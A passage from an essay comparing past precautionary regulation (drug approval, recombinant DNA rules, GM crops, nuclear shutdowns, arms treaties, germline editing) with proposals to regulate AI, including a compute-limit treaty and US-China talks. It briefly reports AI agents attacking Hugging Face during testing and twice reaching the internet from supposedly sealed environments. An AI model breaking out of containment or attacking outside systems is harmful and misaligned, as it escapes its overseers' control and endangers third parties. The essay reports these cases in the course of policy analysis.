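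Companies now usually test a drug on people in three phases. In phase 1, they give it to a few dozen volunteers, most of them healthy, to find a safe dose. In phase 2, they give it to up to a few hundred patients to see whether it seems to work. In phase 3, they compare it with a placebo or an existing treatment in hundreds or thousands of patients. They assign patients to the groups at random, so a large difference between the groups is probably due to the drug.

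Trials of this size miss rare harms and small increases in common illnesses, so regulators also collect reports of side effects after approval. The painkiller Vioxx went on sale in 1999, and its maker withdrew it in 2004 after a trial confirmed that it raised the risk of heart attacks and strokes. Doctors had seen little reason to blame the drug for any one heart attack, because so many of their patients would have had one anyway. The FDA now also searches the insurance and medical records of millions of people for illnesses that are more common among those taking a particular drug.

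### What drug approval costs

Seidman uses one company's paperwork as a measure of the burden. Parke-Davis submitted 27 pages to the FDA for a new drug in 1938, 430 pages for another in 1958, and about 72,000 pages for an anaesthetic in 1968.

In 1973 the economist Sam Peltzman estimated what the 1962 drug rules cost patients. He reasoned that if companies had been selling useless drugs before 1962, demand for a new drug would have fallen as doctors found out, so he compared demand at launch with demand four years later. It hardly changed, and he concluded that there had been little waste for the rules to prevent. He estimated that the rules saved patients about $100 million a year on ineffective drugs, but that patients lost $300 million to $400 million a year through the loss of new drugs and of information about them, and another $50 million through weaker competition. That put the net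 loss at $250 million to $350 million a year.

The largest of these costs came from a fall in new drugs. According to *Theory, Evidence and Examples of FDA Harm*, a website critical of the agency, companies introduced an average of 40 a year before 1962 and 16 a year afterwards, while Peltzman's model predicted 41 a year without the new law.

Peltzman's estimate of the benefits is the weaker part of his case. Seidman points out that doctors generally learn little from experience unless they run large controlled experiments, so a useless drug could sell well for years. The FDA later asked expert panels to review drugs it had approved between 1938 and 1962, and eventually judged about 1,050 of some 3,400 products ineffective.

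The fall in new drugs also had other causes. Henry Grabowski, John Vernon and Lacy Thomas found that the number of new drugs per dollar of research fell about sixfold in the United States during the 1960s. It also fell about threefold in Britain, which had not passed the same law. If Britain shows what would have happened anyway, American regulation still cut the number of new drugs per dollar roughly in half.

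William Wardell, a pharmacologist at the University of Rochester, compared Britain with the United States to study what became known as the drug lag. He found that nearly four times as many new drugs were available only in Britain as only in the United States between 1962 and 1971. One of the drugs available only in Britain was practolol, a type of heart drug called a beta blocker, which he thought could save 10,000 American lives a year. Practolol then turned out to damage some patients' eyes, and its maker withdrew it from general use in the mid-1970s. Later trials showed that other beta blockers prevent deaths after heart attacks. The FDA's caution therefore protected Americans from practolol but also delayed their access to a valuable type of drug.

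The length of testing can determine whether it saves more lives than it loses. Suppose companies have 20 new drugs ready. Nineteen would each save 500 lives a year, and one would kill 5,000 people before anybody traced the deaths to it. An extra year of testing that reveals the bad drug would prevent those 5,000 deaths, but 9,500 people would die waiting for the other drugs. If six months of testing would reveal it just as well, 4,750 people would die waiting, slightly fewer than the testing would save. Politicians will probably choose the longer test anyway, because the bad drug's victims could be identified and represented by lawyers, while nobody could identify the people who died waiting.

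In the late 1980s, people with AIDS organised and protested that they were dying while the FDA reviewed drugs. The agency agreed to approve some medicines on early signs of benefit, with further trials to follow. From 1992, companies paid fees that let the FDA hire more reviewers and commit to deadlines, and review times fell by roughly half. But the political scientist Daniel Carpenter and two colleagues found in 2008 that drugs the FDA approved just before a deadline were more likely to have serious safety problems later.

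Emergencies can justify even faster approval. In *Peltzman Revisited*, Casey Mulligan estimates that the accelerated approval of COVID-19 vaccines in 2020 had unprecedented net benefits. The manufacturers still tested the vaccines on tens of thousands of volunteers, so his estimate supports faster testing and review more than it supports selling untested medicines.

### Could regulators approve AI models in the same way?

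Carpenter is also the best-known defender of approval before sale. In *Reputation and Power* (2010) and related work, he argued that the FDA's veto keeps bad drugs out and also supports research and trust. Without it, a company would have little reason to pay for a trial its drug might fail, and doctors would have less reason to trust the company's claims. Few federal agencies have this "gatekeeping power", according to *Drug Kingpin* in Issues in Science and Technology. learninghealthadam's *How The FDA Remade Drug Development*, a former FDA employee's account of Carpenter's book, says the agency also shaped how scientists think about testing, including the sequence of phases.

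This defence fits AI well in one respect, because outsiders now depend on developers for most evidence about new models. A regulator with a veto could withhold approval until it had seen enough evidence.

In 2024 Carpenter and Carson Ezell were cautious about whether an "FDA for AI" would work. A drug is a fixed substance that a company wants to sell for a named disease, but an AI regulator would have trouble defining the product when a developer keeps updating a model and other firms build it into their own software. An AI agent can also attack people who have never used it, whereas a drug's side effects don't spread from one patient to another. And nobody knows all the harms to test for. They concluded that governments would first need better tests and experience with lighter regulation.

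Slow review is another difficulty. The FDA usually aims to review a new drug in about ten months, and a frontier model may be out of date by then. A regulator could review training methods and large jumps in ability more thoroughly than routine updates, but it would then have to decide when a change is large enough to need the more thorough review, as with the 737 MAX.

The American thalidomide cases apply most directly to AI. The approval system kept the drug off the market but did not protect people who took it during testing. OpenAI's agents likewise attacked Hugging Face during a test. An approval system for AI would therefore need something like the permission that drug companies have needed since 1962 before testing a drug on people.

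### The pause in genetic engineering

In the early 1970s biologists learned to join DNA from different species and put it into bacteria, a technique called recombinant DNA. Some of them feared that their experiments might give bacteria resistance to antibiotics or genes that cause cancer. Issues in Science and Technology's *Novel Technologies and the Choices We Make* recounts how Paul Berg of Stanford University met a few colleagues to discuss these risks. One of them, David Baltimore, recalled of certain experiments that "we didn't want to see them done at all". In July 1974 the group published a letter asking scientists everywhere to hold off on the riskiest work, and they largely complied.

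About 150 people, nearly all of them life scientists, met in February 1975 at Asilomar, a conference centre in California. They agreed that some experiments should stay off limits and that others could go ahead with precautions matched to the risk. In June 1976 the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), which paid for much of the research, turned these recommendations into rules for the laboratories it funded.

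The rules combined physical and biological containment. Physical containment ran from P1 (ordinary good laboratory practice) to P4 (sealed cabinets and airlocks of the kind used for the deadliest microbes). Biological containment relied on bacteria too weak to live outside the laboratory. The middle of its three levels allowed no more than one bacterium in 100 million to survive there. Roy Curtiss of the University of Alabama spent much of 1975 and 1976 breeding a strain that met this standard.

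Research under these rules produced the evidence for relaxing them. In 1977 specialists in infectious disease concluded that the standard laboratory strain of the bacterium *E. coli* was very unlikely to become an epidemic germ, whatever DNA scientists inserted into it. Wallace Rowe and Malcolm Martin of the NIH then tried to cause the harm people feared. In a P4 laboratory, they put the DNA of a mouse tumour virus into bacteria and exposed mice to them. The bacteria almost never infected the mice, and the DNA was far less infectious in this form than as an ordinary virus. Critics replied that a few preparations had caused infections, and that one virus couldn't represent all viruses. The NIH relaxed the rules in steps from January 1979, and within a few years most experiments needed only ordinary precautions.

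Several things made such quick revision possible. The NIH had let most experiments continue under containment, so scientists could learn without exposing the public. Bacteria multiply in under an hour and mice fall ill within weeks, so results came quickly. A modest number of laboratories did the work, and most relied on the same funder. The scientists whom the rules restricted also knew exactly what research they were missing, and they had the standing to complain.

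The rules hindered research, but only slightly. In 1978 Walter Gilbert's team at Harvard had to take its work on the human insulin gene to a military laboratory in England because the work required P4 containment, the strictest level. The experiment failed there. A rival team working with the new company Genentech built the gene from chemicals, which the rules restricted less, and succeeded that summer. Human insulin made by bacteria reached patients in 1982.

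Critics of Asilomar complain mainly about what the meeting left out. The organisers limited it to laboratory safety and excluded biological weapons and the ethics of altering human beings. Soviet scientists attended while their government was starting a secret programme to use genetic engineering in weapons. The public was also largely absent. According to an article in Issues in Science and Technology, self-policing was only a small part of how the United States came to govern the research. The mayor of Cambridge, Massachusetts, opened hearings the same evening the NIH published its rules. A citizens' board met twice a week that autumn, and in February 1977 the city adopted stricter rules than the federal ones, including regular inspections. Cambridge soon became a centre of the biotechnology industry, so the stricter rules evidently didn't drive the work away.

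The original worry had some basis. In 2001 Australian researchers reported that adding one gene to mousepox had produced a virus that killed even some vaccinated mice. The evidence of the 1970s showed that most experiments were safe, and the rules worked well partly because the NIH could relax them for the safe ones while keeping them for the rest.

AI developers can meet some of the same conditions. Only a few companies train frontier models, and a test can be finished in hours. Containment is the weak point. OpenAI's agents twice reached the internet from environments that were supposed to be sealed, and no one has built a capable model that can't function outside the laboratory, as Curtiss bred bacteria that couldn't.

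### Genetically modified crops in Europe

When companies began to sell genetically modified (GM) crops in the 1990s, American regulators treated a GM plant mostly like any other new variety with the same traits. More than 90 percent of American maize, soya and cotton now comes from GM varieties. The European Union (EU), by contrast, approved no new GM crop between October 1998 and 2004, and a World Trade Organization panel ruled in 2006 that the EU had unduly delayed approvals. Since then the EU has approved many GM crops for import, mostly as animal feed, but European farmers grow only one commercially, an insect-resistant maize, mainly in Spain.

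This difference let scientists compare two rich populations, one of which had eaten GM food for 20 years. The US National Academies of Sciences, Engineering, and Medicine reported in 2016 that they had found no sign that GM food had made cancer, obesity, kidney disease or several other conditions rise faster in North America than in western Europe. They concluded from this and from animal feeding studies that GM foods on the market were as safe as conventional ones. A comparison of whole countries could miss a small effect, but it is good evidence against a large one.

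The benefits are more disputed. Wilhelm Klümper and Matin Qaim combined 147 studies in 2014 and found that GM crops had raised yields by 22 percent on average and cut pesticide use by 37 percent, with larger gains in developing countries. But the National Academies found no sign that American yields had risen faster since farmers adopted GM crops. Both findings can be true, because insect-resistant plants help most where farmers had struggled to control insects, and American farmers already had good pesticides. The crops also did some harm, because farmers who grew herbicide-tolerant varieties relied so heavily on one weedkiller that weeds resistant to it spread.

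Europe's fears about food safety therefore look largely unfounded, though some of its concerns about farming seem justified. The restrictions did only modest harm to Europeans, who had plenty of food and could import GM feed. They may have done more harm elsewhere. In 2002 Zambia refused GM maize as food aid during a severe shortage, partly because it feared losing exports to Europe.

The EU is revising its rules for newer techniques such as CRISPR, which lets scientists change a chosen stretch of DNA. Its main law dates from 2001, before these techniques existed. In July 2018 the EU's Court of Justice ruled that the law covers them, although it exempts older methods that use radiation or chemicals to cause random mutations in plants. The European Commission proposed a change in 2023, and the EU adopted it on 17 June 2026. The regulation came into force in July 2026 but won't apply until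 17 July 2028, ten years after the ruling.

Europe Sun's *EP adopts new genomic techniques for plants to boost innovation* describes two categories of plants under the new regulation, based mainly on how much their genes have changed. Plants with only a few changes, of a kind that ordinary breeding could have produced, will count as conventional once officials have verified this. Plants with more extensive changes still need a risk assessment and authorisation under the GM rules. At Parliament's request, plants that tolerate herbicides or produce insecticides can't count as conventional, however small the change.

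Opponents think the EU has loosened its gene-editing rules too much. In *New GMOs* (EUbusiness, 2026), they complain that Parliament failed to protect farmers, consumers and breeders. Supporters of gene editing want the rules loosened further. *Update on Gene Editing in Agriculture in the EU* (Regnault-Roger, Thibier and Pezzotti, 2026) lists the remaining limits, including restrictions in organic farming, worries about patents, and the lack of a similar route for farm animals and microbes.

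Even this revision keeps crops carrying genes from unrelated species under the old rules, so it is not an admission that the earlier alarm was false. Europe lacked several conditions that had helped the NIH revise its rules. Activists destroyed field trials, so there was less European evidence. National governments often deadlocked over approvals. Most shoppers had no reason to miss a crop they had never bought, so they did not press for approval as people with AIDS had pressed for new drugs.

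### Deaths from closing nuclear plants

In the years after the Fukushima accident of March 2011, Japan shut down all its nuclear reactors, which had supplied about a quarter of its electricity. Power companies burned imported fossil fuels instead, and electricity prices rose by up to 38 percent in some regions. In 2019, the economists Matthew Neidell, Shinsuke Uchida and Marcella Veronesi examined whether people had died because higher prices led them to heat their homes less.

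They used the fact that some regions had relied on nuclear power more than others, so prices rose by different amounts. They estimated how much less electricity people used when the price went up, and then how many more people died in very cold weather. In 21 large cities with 28 percent of Japan's population, they attributed at least 1,280 extra deaths to higher prices between 2011 and 2014. If the rest of the country responded similarly, the total would be about 4,600. By contrast, the Japanese government has attributed one death to radiation from the accident, although some projections of later cancers run to a hundred or more. More than 2,000 people in Fukushima prefecture died from causes linked to the disaster's aftermath, many of them elderly people whom the authorities had moved out of hospitals and care homes.

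The estimate depends on separating the effect of prices from everything else that happened after the earthquake, tsunami and meltdown. The government was also urging people to save electricity, and Guojun He and Takanao Tanaka later found that this campaign increased deaths in hot weather. Prices rose partly because of world fuel prices and the exchange rate. On the other hand, the figure leaves out deaths from the extra air pollution. The estimate is stronger evidence that the shutdown caused a substantial number of deaths than it is of the exact number.

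Germany closed eight of its 17 reactors in 2011 and the last three in April 2023. To study the first closures, Stephen Jarvis, Olivier Deschenes and Akshaya Jha trained a statistical model on hourly power plant records to predict how each plant would have run if the reactors had stayed open. They found that coal plants and imports replaced most of the lost nuclear power. In 2019 they estimated that the extra pollution caused about 1,100 additional deaths a year. When they published their paper in 2022, they put the policy's total cost at €3 billion to €8 billion a year, most of it from those deaths.

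Critics can object that the phase-out helped win support for wind and solar power, which grow at the same pace in the model with or without it. The number of deaths also depends on how dangerous small amounts of air pollution are. The benefit of closure is mostly avoiding a rare disaster, whose probability nobody can measure well.

That last objection would change the answer only if the error were large. Suppose a major accident in Germany would cost €200 billion. The lowest estimate of the cost of closing eight reactors is €3 billion a year. For the closures to break even, the reactors would need a combined 1.5 percent chance per year of such an accident (3 ÷ 200). By 2011 the world had had three well-known meltdown accidents in about 14,500 years of reactor operation. At that rate, eight reactors would have a chance of about 0.17 percent a year, so the German reactors would have to be about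 nine times as dangerous as the world average. Someone who gives extra weight to catastrophes might still favour closing them, but would have to accept the deaths from coal.

Sunstein's objection that precaution creates its own risks is especially strong here because the substitute was known to be deadly. OECD's *Understanding and Applying the Precautionary Principle in the Energy Transition* makes a similar point about climate change, arguing that the question is which choice is the precautionary one. For AI, the equivalent question is what people would use instead. A hospital without an AI system for reading scans would still have radiologists, while a company barred from using a closed model might turn to an open-weight one with fewer safeguards.

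Japan can also reverse its nuclear shutdown more easily than Germany can. It kept many of its reactors in working order and has restarted more than a dozen since 2015 under stricter safety rules, while Germany has been dismantling its plants. A government that pauses a technology can keep more of the option value of waiting if it also pays to keep the equipment and skilled staff.

### How common are false alarms?

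Single cases can't show how often regulators are wrong. In *The precautionary principle and false alarms*, a chapter of a 2013 report for the European Environment Agency, Hansen and Tickner tried to count false alarms. They collected 88 alleged cases by searching the writings of critics of regulation and interviewing experts. Only four met their criteria, which were that the alarm had led to regulation and that scientists had at least "high confidence" (67 percent or more) that the feared risk did not exist.

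| Hansen and Tickner's verdict | Cases |
|---|---|
| The jury is still out | 32 |
| The risk was real | 28 |
| Nobody regulated it | 11 |
| Critics looked at too few of the risks | 7 |
| Reducing one risk would have raised another | 6 |
| False alarm | 4 |

One of the four was the American swine flu programme of 1976. After a new strain infected 12 soldiers and one died, President Ford decided to vaccinate the whole population. An adviser had suggested making the vaccine and storing it until the threat became clearer, but officials feared that distributing it would then take too long. About 40 million people were vaccinated. The epidemic never came, and the government stopped the programme when the vaccine seemed to be causing a rare nerve disease. Another was the Department of Agriculture's decision in 1971 to have farmers plant extra maize in case a plant disease returned, which, like the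 vaccination programme, did not restrict a technology.

The remaining two cases were restrictions that lasted a long time. American regulators withdrew permission for irradiated canned bacon in 1968, after studies suggested that it harmed animals, and did not begin to allow irradiation of other foods again until the 1980s. American law required a cancer warning on products containing the sweetener saccharin from 1977 until Congress removed the requirement in 2000. Saccharin had caused tumours in rats, but by a process that does not seem to operate in people. These two cases are evidence against Hansen and Tickner's suggestion that regulators can catch over-regulation quickly. The restrictions did fairly little harm because people had substitutes, such as other sweeteners and better kitchen hygiene.

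Hansen and Tickner's figures can't support their conclusion that false alarms are "few and far between". In *Regulatory False Positives*, Cox (2007) objected that an earlier version of the study classified many highly uncertain risks as real, for instance by treating a disputed statistical link as proof of cause. Its standards were also lopsided, because an alarm counted as false only if scientists were confident that there was no risk. Excluding the 24 cases that failed for other reasons, 4 of the remaining 64 (6 percent) would be false alarms if every undecided case turned out to be a real risk, and 36 (56 percent) if every one turned out harmless and had led to regulation.

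Even that range is hard to use because the 88 cases are ones that critics chose to complain about, not a sample of all precautionary rules. Critics would have missed any restriction that stopped a product before anyone had heard of it. The classification also excludes the most expensive candidates. GM crops were classed as undecided, and nuclear power as a case where critics had looked at too few risks, because waste and cost had also counted against it. Hansen and Tickner have a point about cost, since American utilities had put off 122 of 191 planned reactors by late 1975, well before Three Mile Island. But without nuclear power and GM crops, the study is little help in estimating the losses from the largest mistakes. It is more useful as a check on critics, since at least 28 of their supposed false alarms, including acid rain and damage to the ozone layer, were about real dangers.

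### Is Europe more cautious than the United States?

People often cite GM crops as proof that Europe is more cautious than the United States. In *The Politics of Precaution* (2012), the political scientist David Vogel argued that American health, safety and environmental rules were stricter than Europe's from 1960 to 1990, and that Europe's then became stricter. *The Reality of Precaution* (2011), edited by Jonathan Wiener and three colleagues, found no such reversal.

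Vogel and Wiener disagree mainly because they chose their cases differently. Vogel studied prominent disputes, while Wiener's book used a random sample of risks as well as a dozen case studies. Hammitt, Wiener and colleagues (2005) describe the sample in *Precautionary Regulation in Europe and the United States*. They gathered almost 11,000 mentions of risks from published lists, merged duplicates to get 2,878 different risks, and drew 100 at random. For each risk, they scored whether European or American rules were stricter in each year from 1970 to 2004. On average, they found no significant difference over the whole period and only a modest shift towards greater European caution after about 1990.

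Wiener, Swedlow and colleagues (2013), in *Better Ways to Study Regulatory Elephants*, report that Europe and the United States were equally strict throughout for about a third of the risks. The two fully traded places, as Vogel had described, on only 5 percent. In the case studies, Europe became more cautious about GM food, toxic chemicals and climate change, while the United States became more cautious about mad cow disease, fine particles in the air, smoking and terrorism. Wiener and colleagues attribute these differences mostly to particular crises and institutions rather than to national character.

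Random selection is the better way to find out how strict two governments are in general, because disagreement between the two sides is part of what makes a dispute prominent. But the lists used here came mostly from academic research in English, with more than four times as many entries for the United States alone as for Europe alone. Every risk also counted equally, so a minor hazard at work could weigh as much as nuclear power. A random 100 will include few new technologies with very large possible effects, so anyone studying how governments treat those has to use hand-picked cases and accept the bias.

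Both books also measure how strict the rules were, not whether they were right. Stricter rules on smoking could save lives, for example, while stricter rules on irradiated food could achieve nothing. American regulators held back new medicines in the 1960s while British regulators let them through, but three decades later Europe held back GM crops. This reversal weakens the common prediction that Europe will regulate AI heavily and the United States lightly because each has always treated risk that way.

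## Can restriction hold against competition?

Even a wise restriction achieves little if people break it. Europe could keep GM crops out of its fields whatever American farmers did. A country that gives up a weapon or a powerful kind of AI takes a bigger risk, because a rival that carries on may gain an advantage. Rivals may therefore break a restriction even if everyone would be better off keeping to it.

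### The Baruch Plan

In 1945 only the United States had atomic bombs. Two of its senior science officials, Vannevar Bush and James Conant, had warned the year before that other countries could catch up within four years. *International Control of Powerful Technology* (Zaidi and Dafoe, 2021) describes how the American government then offered to give up its monopoly.

A committee under Dean Acheson and David Lilienthal drew up a plan in March 1946, with advice from the physicist J. Robert Oppenheimer. The committee thought inspections alone would not be enough, so it proposed that a United Nations authority own the world's uranium and run every activity that could lead to a bomb. The authority would spread its plants among several countries, so that none would have a decisive advantage if the scheme collapsed. The United States would hand over its bombs last.

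Bernard Baruch, the financier who presented the plan to the UN that June, made it tougher. He wanted "immediate, swift, and sure punishment" for violators, with no Security Council veto, and a survey of Soviet resources as the first step. The Soviet Union replied with a plan that would have countries first destroy all atomic weapons, within three months, and would keep the veto. In December ten members of the UN's atomic commission voted for Baruch's plan, but the Soviet Union and Poland abstained, which in practice ended the plan.

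The order of the steps was one obstacle. Henry Wallace, the US commerce secretary, complained that Baruch was asking the Soviet Union to reveal its only two bargaining chips, its secret research and its unknown uranium reserves, before the Americans decided whether to continue. Inspection was another obstacle, because any inspection thorough enough to reassure the Americans would also have shown them which sites to bomb. Zaidi and Dafoe find it hard to imagine a scheme that would have satisfied both sides.

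Neither government wanted a deal much, either. Many American officials expected to keep their monopoly for years, and Stalin had already committed to building a bomb. Zaidi and Dafoe conclude that better diplomacy would probably not have saved the plan, though they note that historians know much less about Soviet decisions than about American ones. The Soviet Union first tested a bomb in August 1949, and by 1959 there were more than 10,000 nuclear weapons.

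### The Non-Proliferation Treaty

The Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 was much less ambitious. The five countries that had already tested nuclear weapons could keep them but promised to negotiate about disarmament. Other members promised not to acquire any and to accept inspections by the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA). In return, they could get help with nuclear power. Hatz cites Boudreaux and colleagues, who argue that the treaty became possible only once the superpowers could destroy each other and both stood to gain from preventing other countries from acquiring nuclear weapons.

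Nine countries have nuclear weapons today, far fewer than President Kennedy feared. South Africa built six bombs and dismantled them. Sweden, South Korea, Taiwan and others started programmes and gave them up, often because the United States offered protection or threatened to withdraw it. The Non-Proliferation Treaty is therefore only part of the reason so few countries have these weapons.

Nuclear inspections work as well as they do because a bomb needs material that is scarce and hard to make. The IAEA treats 25 kilograms of uranium-235 in highly enriched uranium, or 8 kilograms of plutonium, as roughly enough for one bomb. Only 0.7 percent of natural uranium is uranium-235, so a uranium bomb takes at least 3.5 tonnes of natural uranium (25 ÷ 0.007) and a plant to enrich it. A plutonium bomb takes a reactor and a chemical plant to extract the plutonium. Inspectors can weigh the material,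 seal it and compare it with the records, so they can notice that some is missing without having to judge a government's intentions.

Governments have still cheated. Iraq ran a secret weapons programme in the 1980s while inspectors visited its declared sites, and the programme's discovery in 1991 led the IAEA to seek wider powers. North Korea announced its withdrawal from the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 2003 and tested a bomb in 2006. The historian Elisabeth Röhrlich writes in *Can nuclear history serve as a laboratory* that states adopted the inspection rules they would accept, not the most foolproof ones available. She also disputes the common claim that nuclear technology, unlike AI, has a clear line between peaceful and dangerous uses, pointing out that most nuclear crises were partly disputes about where that line lay.

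### The Biological Weapons Convention

The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 bans a whole class of weapons, but it has no inspectors. The United States had given up its own biological weapons in 1969, partly because officials saw little military use for them when the country already had nuclear weapons.

The Soviet Union signed the convention and then greatly expanded its programme. The programme employed tens of thousands of people, and much of the work took place in Biopreparat, a supposedly civilian organisation. In 1979 anthrax leaked from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed more than 60 people. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat. A senior scientist defected to Britain in 1989 and described the programme, and President Yeltsin acknowledged it in 1992.

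Other governments found the programme hard to detect because the same equipment can make a vaccine or a weapon. Microbes also multiply, so an inspector has no fixed quantity to count, and a few grams can replace a destroyed stockpile. The lack of inspections also hurt the side that obeyed, because the United States had stopped its own programme but had no good way to prove it. Ken Alibek, a former deputy head of Biopreparat, said that he and his colleagues had believed the Americans were cheating too.

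### Gene-edited babies

Human germline editing means changing the DNA of an embryo, egg or sperm so that any resulting child can pass the change on. No treaty enforces a worldwide ban. In 2015 an international meeting of scientists said it would be irresponsible to start a pregnancy this way until the safety questions were settled and society broadly agreed. Many countries already had laws against it.

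In November 2018 He Jiankui, a scientist in Shenzhen, announced the birth of twin girls whose embryos he had edited to resist HIV. Scientists around the world condemned him, partly because the edits offered the girls little benefit, since clinics can already prevent a father's HIV from infecting his child. A Chinese court sentenced He to three years in prison in December 2019. China later made implanting edited embryos a crime, but a third child with edited genes had already been born.

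A 2020 survey by Françoise Baylis and colleagues found that 75 countries banned pregnancies from genetically edited embryos, five of them with exceptions, and that no country expressly allowed them. This restraint is now under more pressure. In 2025 an American start-up, Preventive, announced about $30 million in funding to study whether embryo editing could be made safe. Scientific societies called for a ten-year moratorium the same year.

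The ban on creating gene-edited babies has held well, with only three known births. But outsiders learned of the breach largely because He Jiankui, the scientist responsible, wanted recognition. A clinic that wanted only paying customers could keep quiet, so the true number may be higher.

### Technologies that people left alone

Katja Grace of the research group AI Impacts argues in *Let's Think About Slowing Down AI* (2022) that people turn down tempting technologies more often than they realise. Her examples include human cloning, geoengineering and gene drives, which spread a chosen gene through a wild population. She also cites vaccines against strep A, a bacterium that kills about 500,000 people a year. American regulators blocked human trials of these vaccines from the 1970s until the 2000s.

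Her list refutes the claim that somebody always builds whatever is possible and profitable, but it is weaker evidence about AI because many of the examples offered little immediate reward. A cloned child would take 20 years to grow up and would give no government an advantage over its neighbours. The strep A vaccine was valuable, but mostly to people who had no influence over the regulators.

Restrictions have a worse record when the reward is quick and large. Britain, whose industrial lead was based on textile machinery, banned the export of much of it until 1843, but smugglers and emigrants took the designs abroad. Samuel Slater memorized the details, left for America in 1789, and soon had a cotton mill running in Rhode Island.

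### When cheating pays

A simple model explains much of this. Suppose a government would gain G by secretly breaking an agreement, and would lose L if others caught it in time to respond, which happens with probability d. Cheating pays if (1 − d) × G is more than d × L, so the agreement deters it only if

d > G ÷ (G + L)

If L is 10 and G is 2, a 17 percent chance of detection is enough. If L stays at 10, the chance has to be above 50 percent when G is 10 and above 91 percent when G is 100.

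When there are few suppliers, cheating is more likely to be detected, and other governments can cut off the cheating government's supply. If governments share a fear that the technology might destroy their own countries, each also expects to gain less from cheating.

| | Nuclear weapons after 1968 | Biological weapons | Gene-edited babies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Can outsiders detect the activity? | Usually | Rarely | Only if someone talks |
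| Are there few suppliers? | Yes | No | No |
| Do the parties share a fear? | Yes, of nuclear war and further spread | Partly | Yes, of harm to the child and descendants |
| Is the gain from cheating small? | No | The Americans thought so, but Soviet leaders did not | Yes, so far |
| Result | Nine nuclear states | A huge secret programme | Three known births |

One favourable condition can make up for the lack of another. Germline editing is easy to hide, but few people have had much reason to do it. Nuclear weapons are very tempting, but hard to make in secret.

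### Chips, weights and a proposed treaty

Specialised chips are the best candidate for AI's equivalent of uranium. Training a frontier model takes huge numbers of them, in data centres that use as much electricity as a city. One Taiwanese company, TSMC, makes most of the world's advanced AI chips, and one Dutch company, ASML, makes the machines that print their finest patterns.

Researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which Yudkowsky founded, based a draft treaty on these facts. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, propose a coalition led by the United States and China. It would measure each training run by the number of calculations involved:

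- Developers could not train any model with more than 10²⁴ calculations. Some well-known models of 2025, such as DeepSeek-R1, had already used about four times that.
- Training with between 10²² and 10²⁴ calculations would need approval and monitoring.
- Nobody could keep more computing power than 16 H100s provide outside a monitored site. The H100 is an AI chip that Nvidia released in 2022, and 16 of them cost about $500,000 in 2025.

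The arithmetic supports the limit of 16 chips. If each H100 does about 10¹⁵ useful calculations per second, 16 of them would need about two years to perform 10²⁴, but only about a week to perform 10²². The treaty would therefore be much better at preventing large violations than small ones.

Counting chips would not be enough for long, because better methods reduce the computing power needed for a given ability by about two thirds every year. At that rate, a model that takes 10²⁴ calculations to train today would take fewer than 10²² in a little over four years (3⁴·² ≈ 100), few enough that nobody would need permission to train it. Scher and colleagues therefore also want to ban some AI research. They estimate that only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills for this research, and would check on them through interviews, intelligence work and rewards for whistleblowers.

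Verification is the weakest part of the scheme. Inspectors could track chips much as they track uranium, but research on better methods is harder to detect, as the Soviet biological programme was, because a small team can do it in an ordinary building without leaving any material to weigh. Inspection also raises the same problem as it did in 1946. Inspectors can't tell from above whether a data centre is training a new model or running an old one, so they would at first need constant physical access, and could learn military or commercial secrets. Scher and colleagues admit this, and they also expect each side to assume that the other is hiding chips, which is why they would have intelligence agencies search for existing chips.

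The treaty would have to be in place before dangerous models exist. After that, governments would have to control who runs those models as well as who trains new ones, and running a model takes far less hardware than training one. If a developer has published a dangerous model's weights, it is probably too late, because nobody can recall them. Quartz (2026) reports that Chinese officials have discussed limiting foreign access to China's most capable models, which might reduce such releases. But at a conference in July, Xi Jinping presented China as the leading champion of open-source AI, so China also has something to gain from publishing weights.

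Scher and colleagues concede that the treaty would end the United States' lead and mean forgoing useful AI, perhaps for decades, and that the political will for it doesn't exist. They propose building up to it in stages. For countries that refuse to comply, they would start with diplomacy and sanctions and leave room for stronger action to disrupt their AI work. Hatz describes a related proposal by Dan Hendrycks and colleagues, called Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, in which rivals deter each other from racing to superintelligence by threatening to sabotage any attempt. Both schemes depend on detecting projects early, and a mistaken accusation could start a war.

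### Talks between the United States and China

The two governments have begun much more modest talks. They agreed on a dialogue about AI during President Trump's visit to China in May 2026, according to Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026). When Xi visited Washington in September, they scheduled a further exchange for November and agreed to create a channel for communicating about AI incidents. Both steps appear in American accounts and in China's official list of results, in Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026). But Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, notes that nobody has said which incidents would warrant using the channel or what each side would tell the other.

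The leaders met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed no major military operation should start unless a human is involved (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). Udinmwen (2026), in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, points out that neither side has explained how this would work. The agreement would be very hard to verify, because a human who approves every recommendation within seconds is still "involved". It also doesn't limit how capable either country's AI can become.

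Shared fear is growing but uneven. The Carnegie Endowment (2026), a research organisation in Washington, notes that the Shanghai AI Laboratory now tests models for extreme risks and that an Anthropic co-founder found its results similar to his own company's. But in Shenzhen, Xi called for AI to remain under human control while Trump warned that regulation could hamper innovation, according to Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026). Xi's words are weak evidence of what China would accept, because both sides in 1946 kept negotiating partly for propaganda, and the country that is behind has an interest in slowing the leader.

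American chip policy may also have conflicting effects. A few days before the Shenzhen meeting, the US Commerce Department tightened China's access to advanced chips, including those that Chinese companies rent in other countries. This slows a rival, and Bessent thinks Chinese chip-makers are probably many years behind. But Asia Times (2026) describes a consensus in China that more restrictions will push its companies towards self-sufficiency. If they succeed, the world will have more suppliers, and a treaty based on tracking chips will be harder to enforce.

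Many specialists therefore advise against a grand bargain for now. Carnegie rejects trading chips for safety promises. In *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks*, MacCarthy and Schonander (2026) want officials and engineers to exchange technical methods for handling cyberattacks, weapons-related misuse and unreliable models, and to keep export controls out of these exchanges. The exchanges would not restrain anyone, but they could build some of the shared understanding of danger that was missing in 1946. Washington and Moscow set up their hotline in 1963, after the Cuban missile crisis, and signed the Non-Proliferation Treaty five years later.

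### Would restraint help the less careful?

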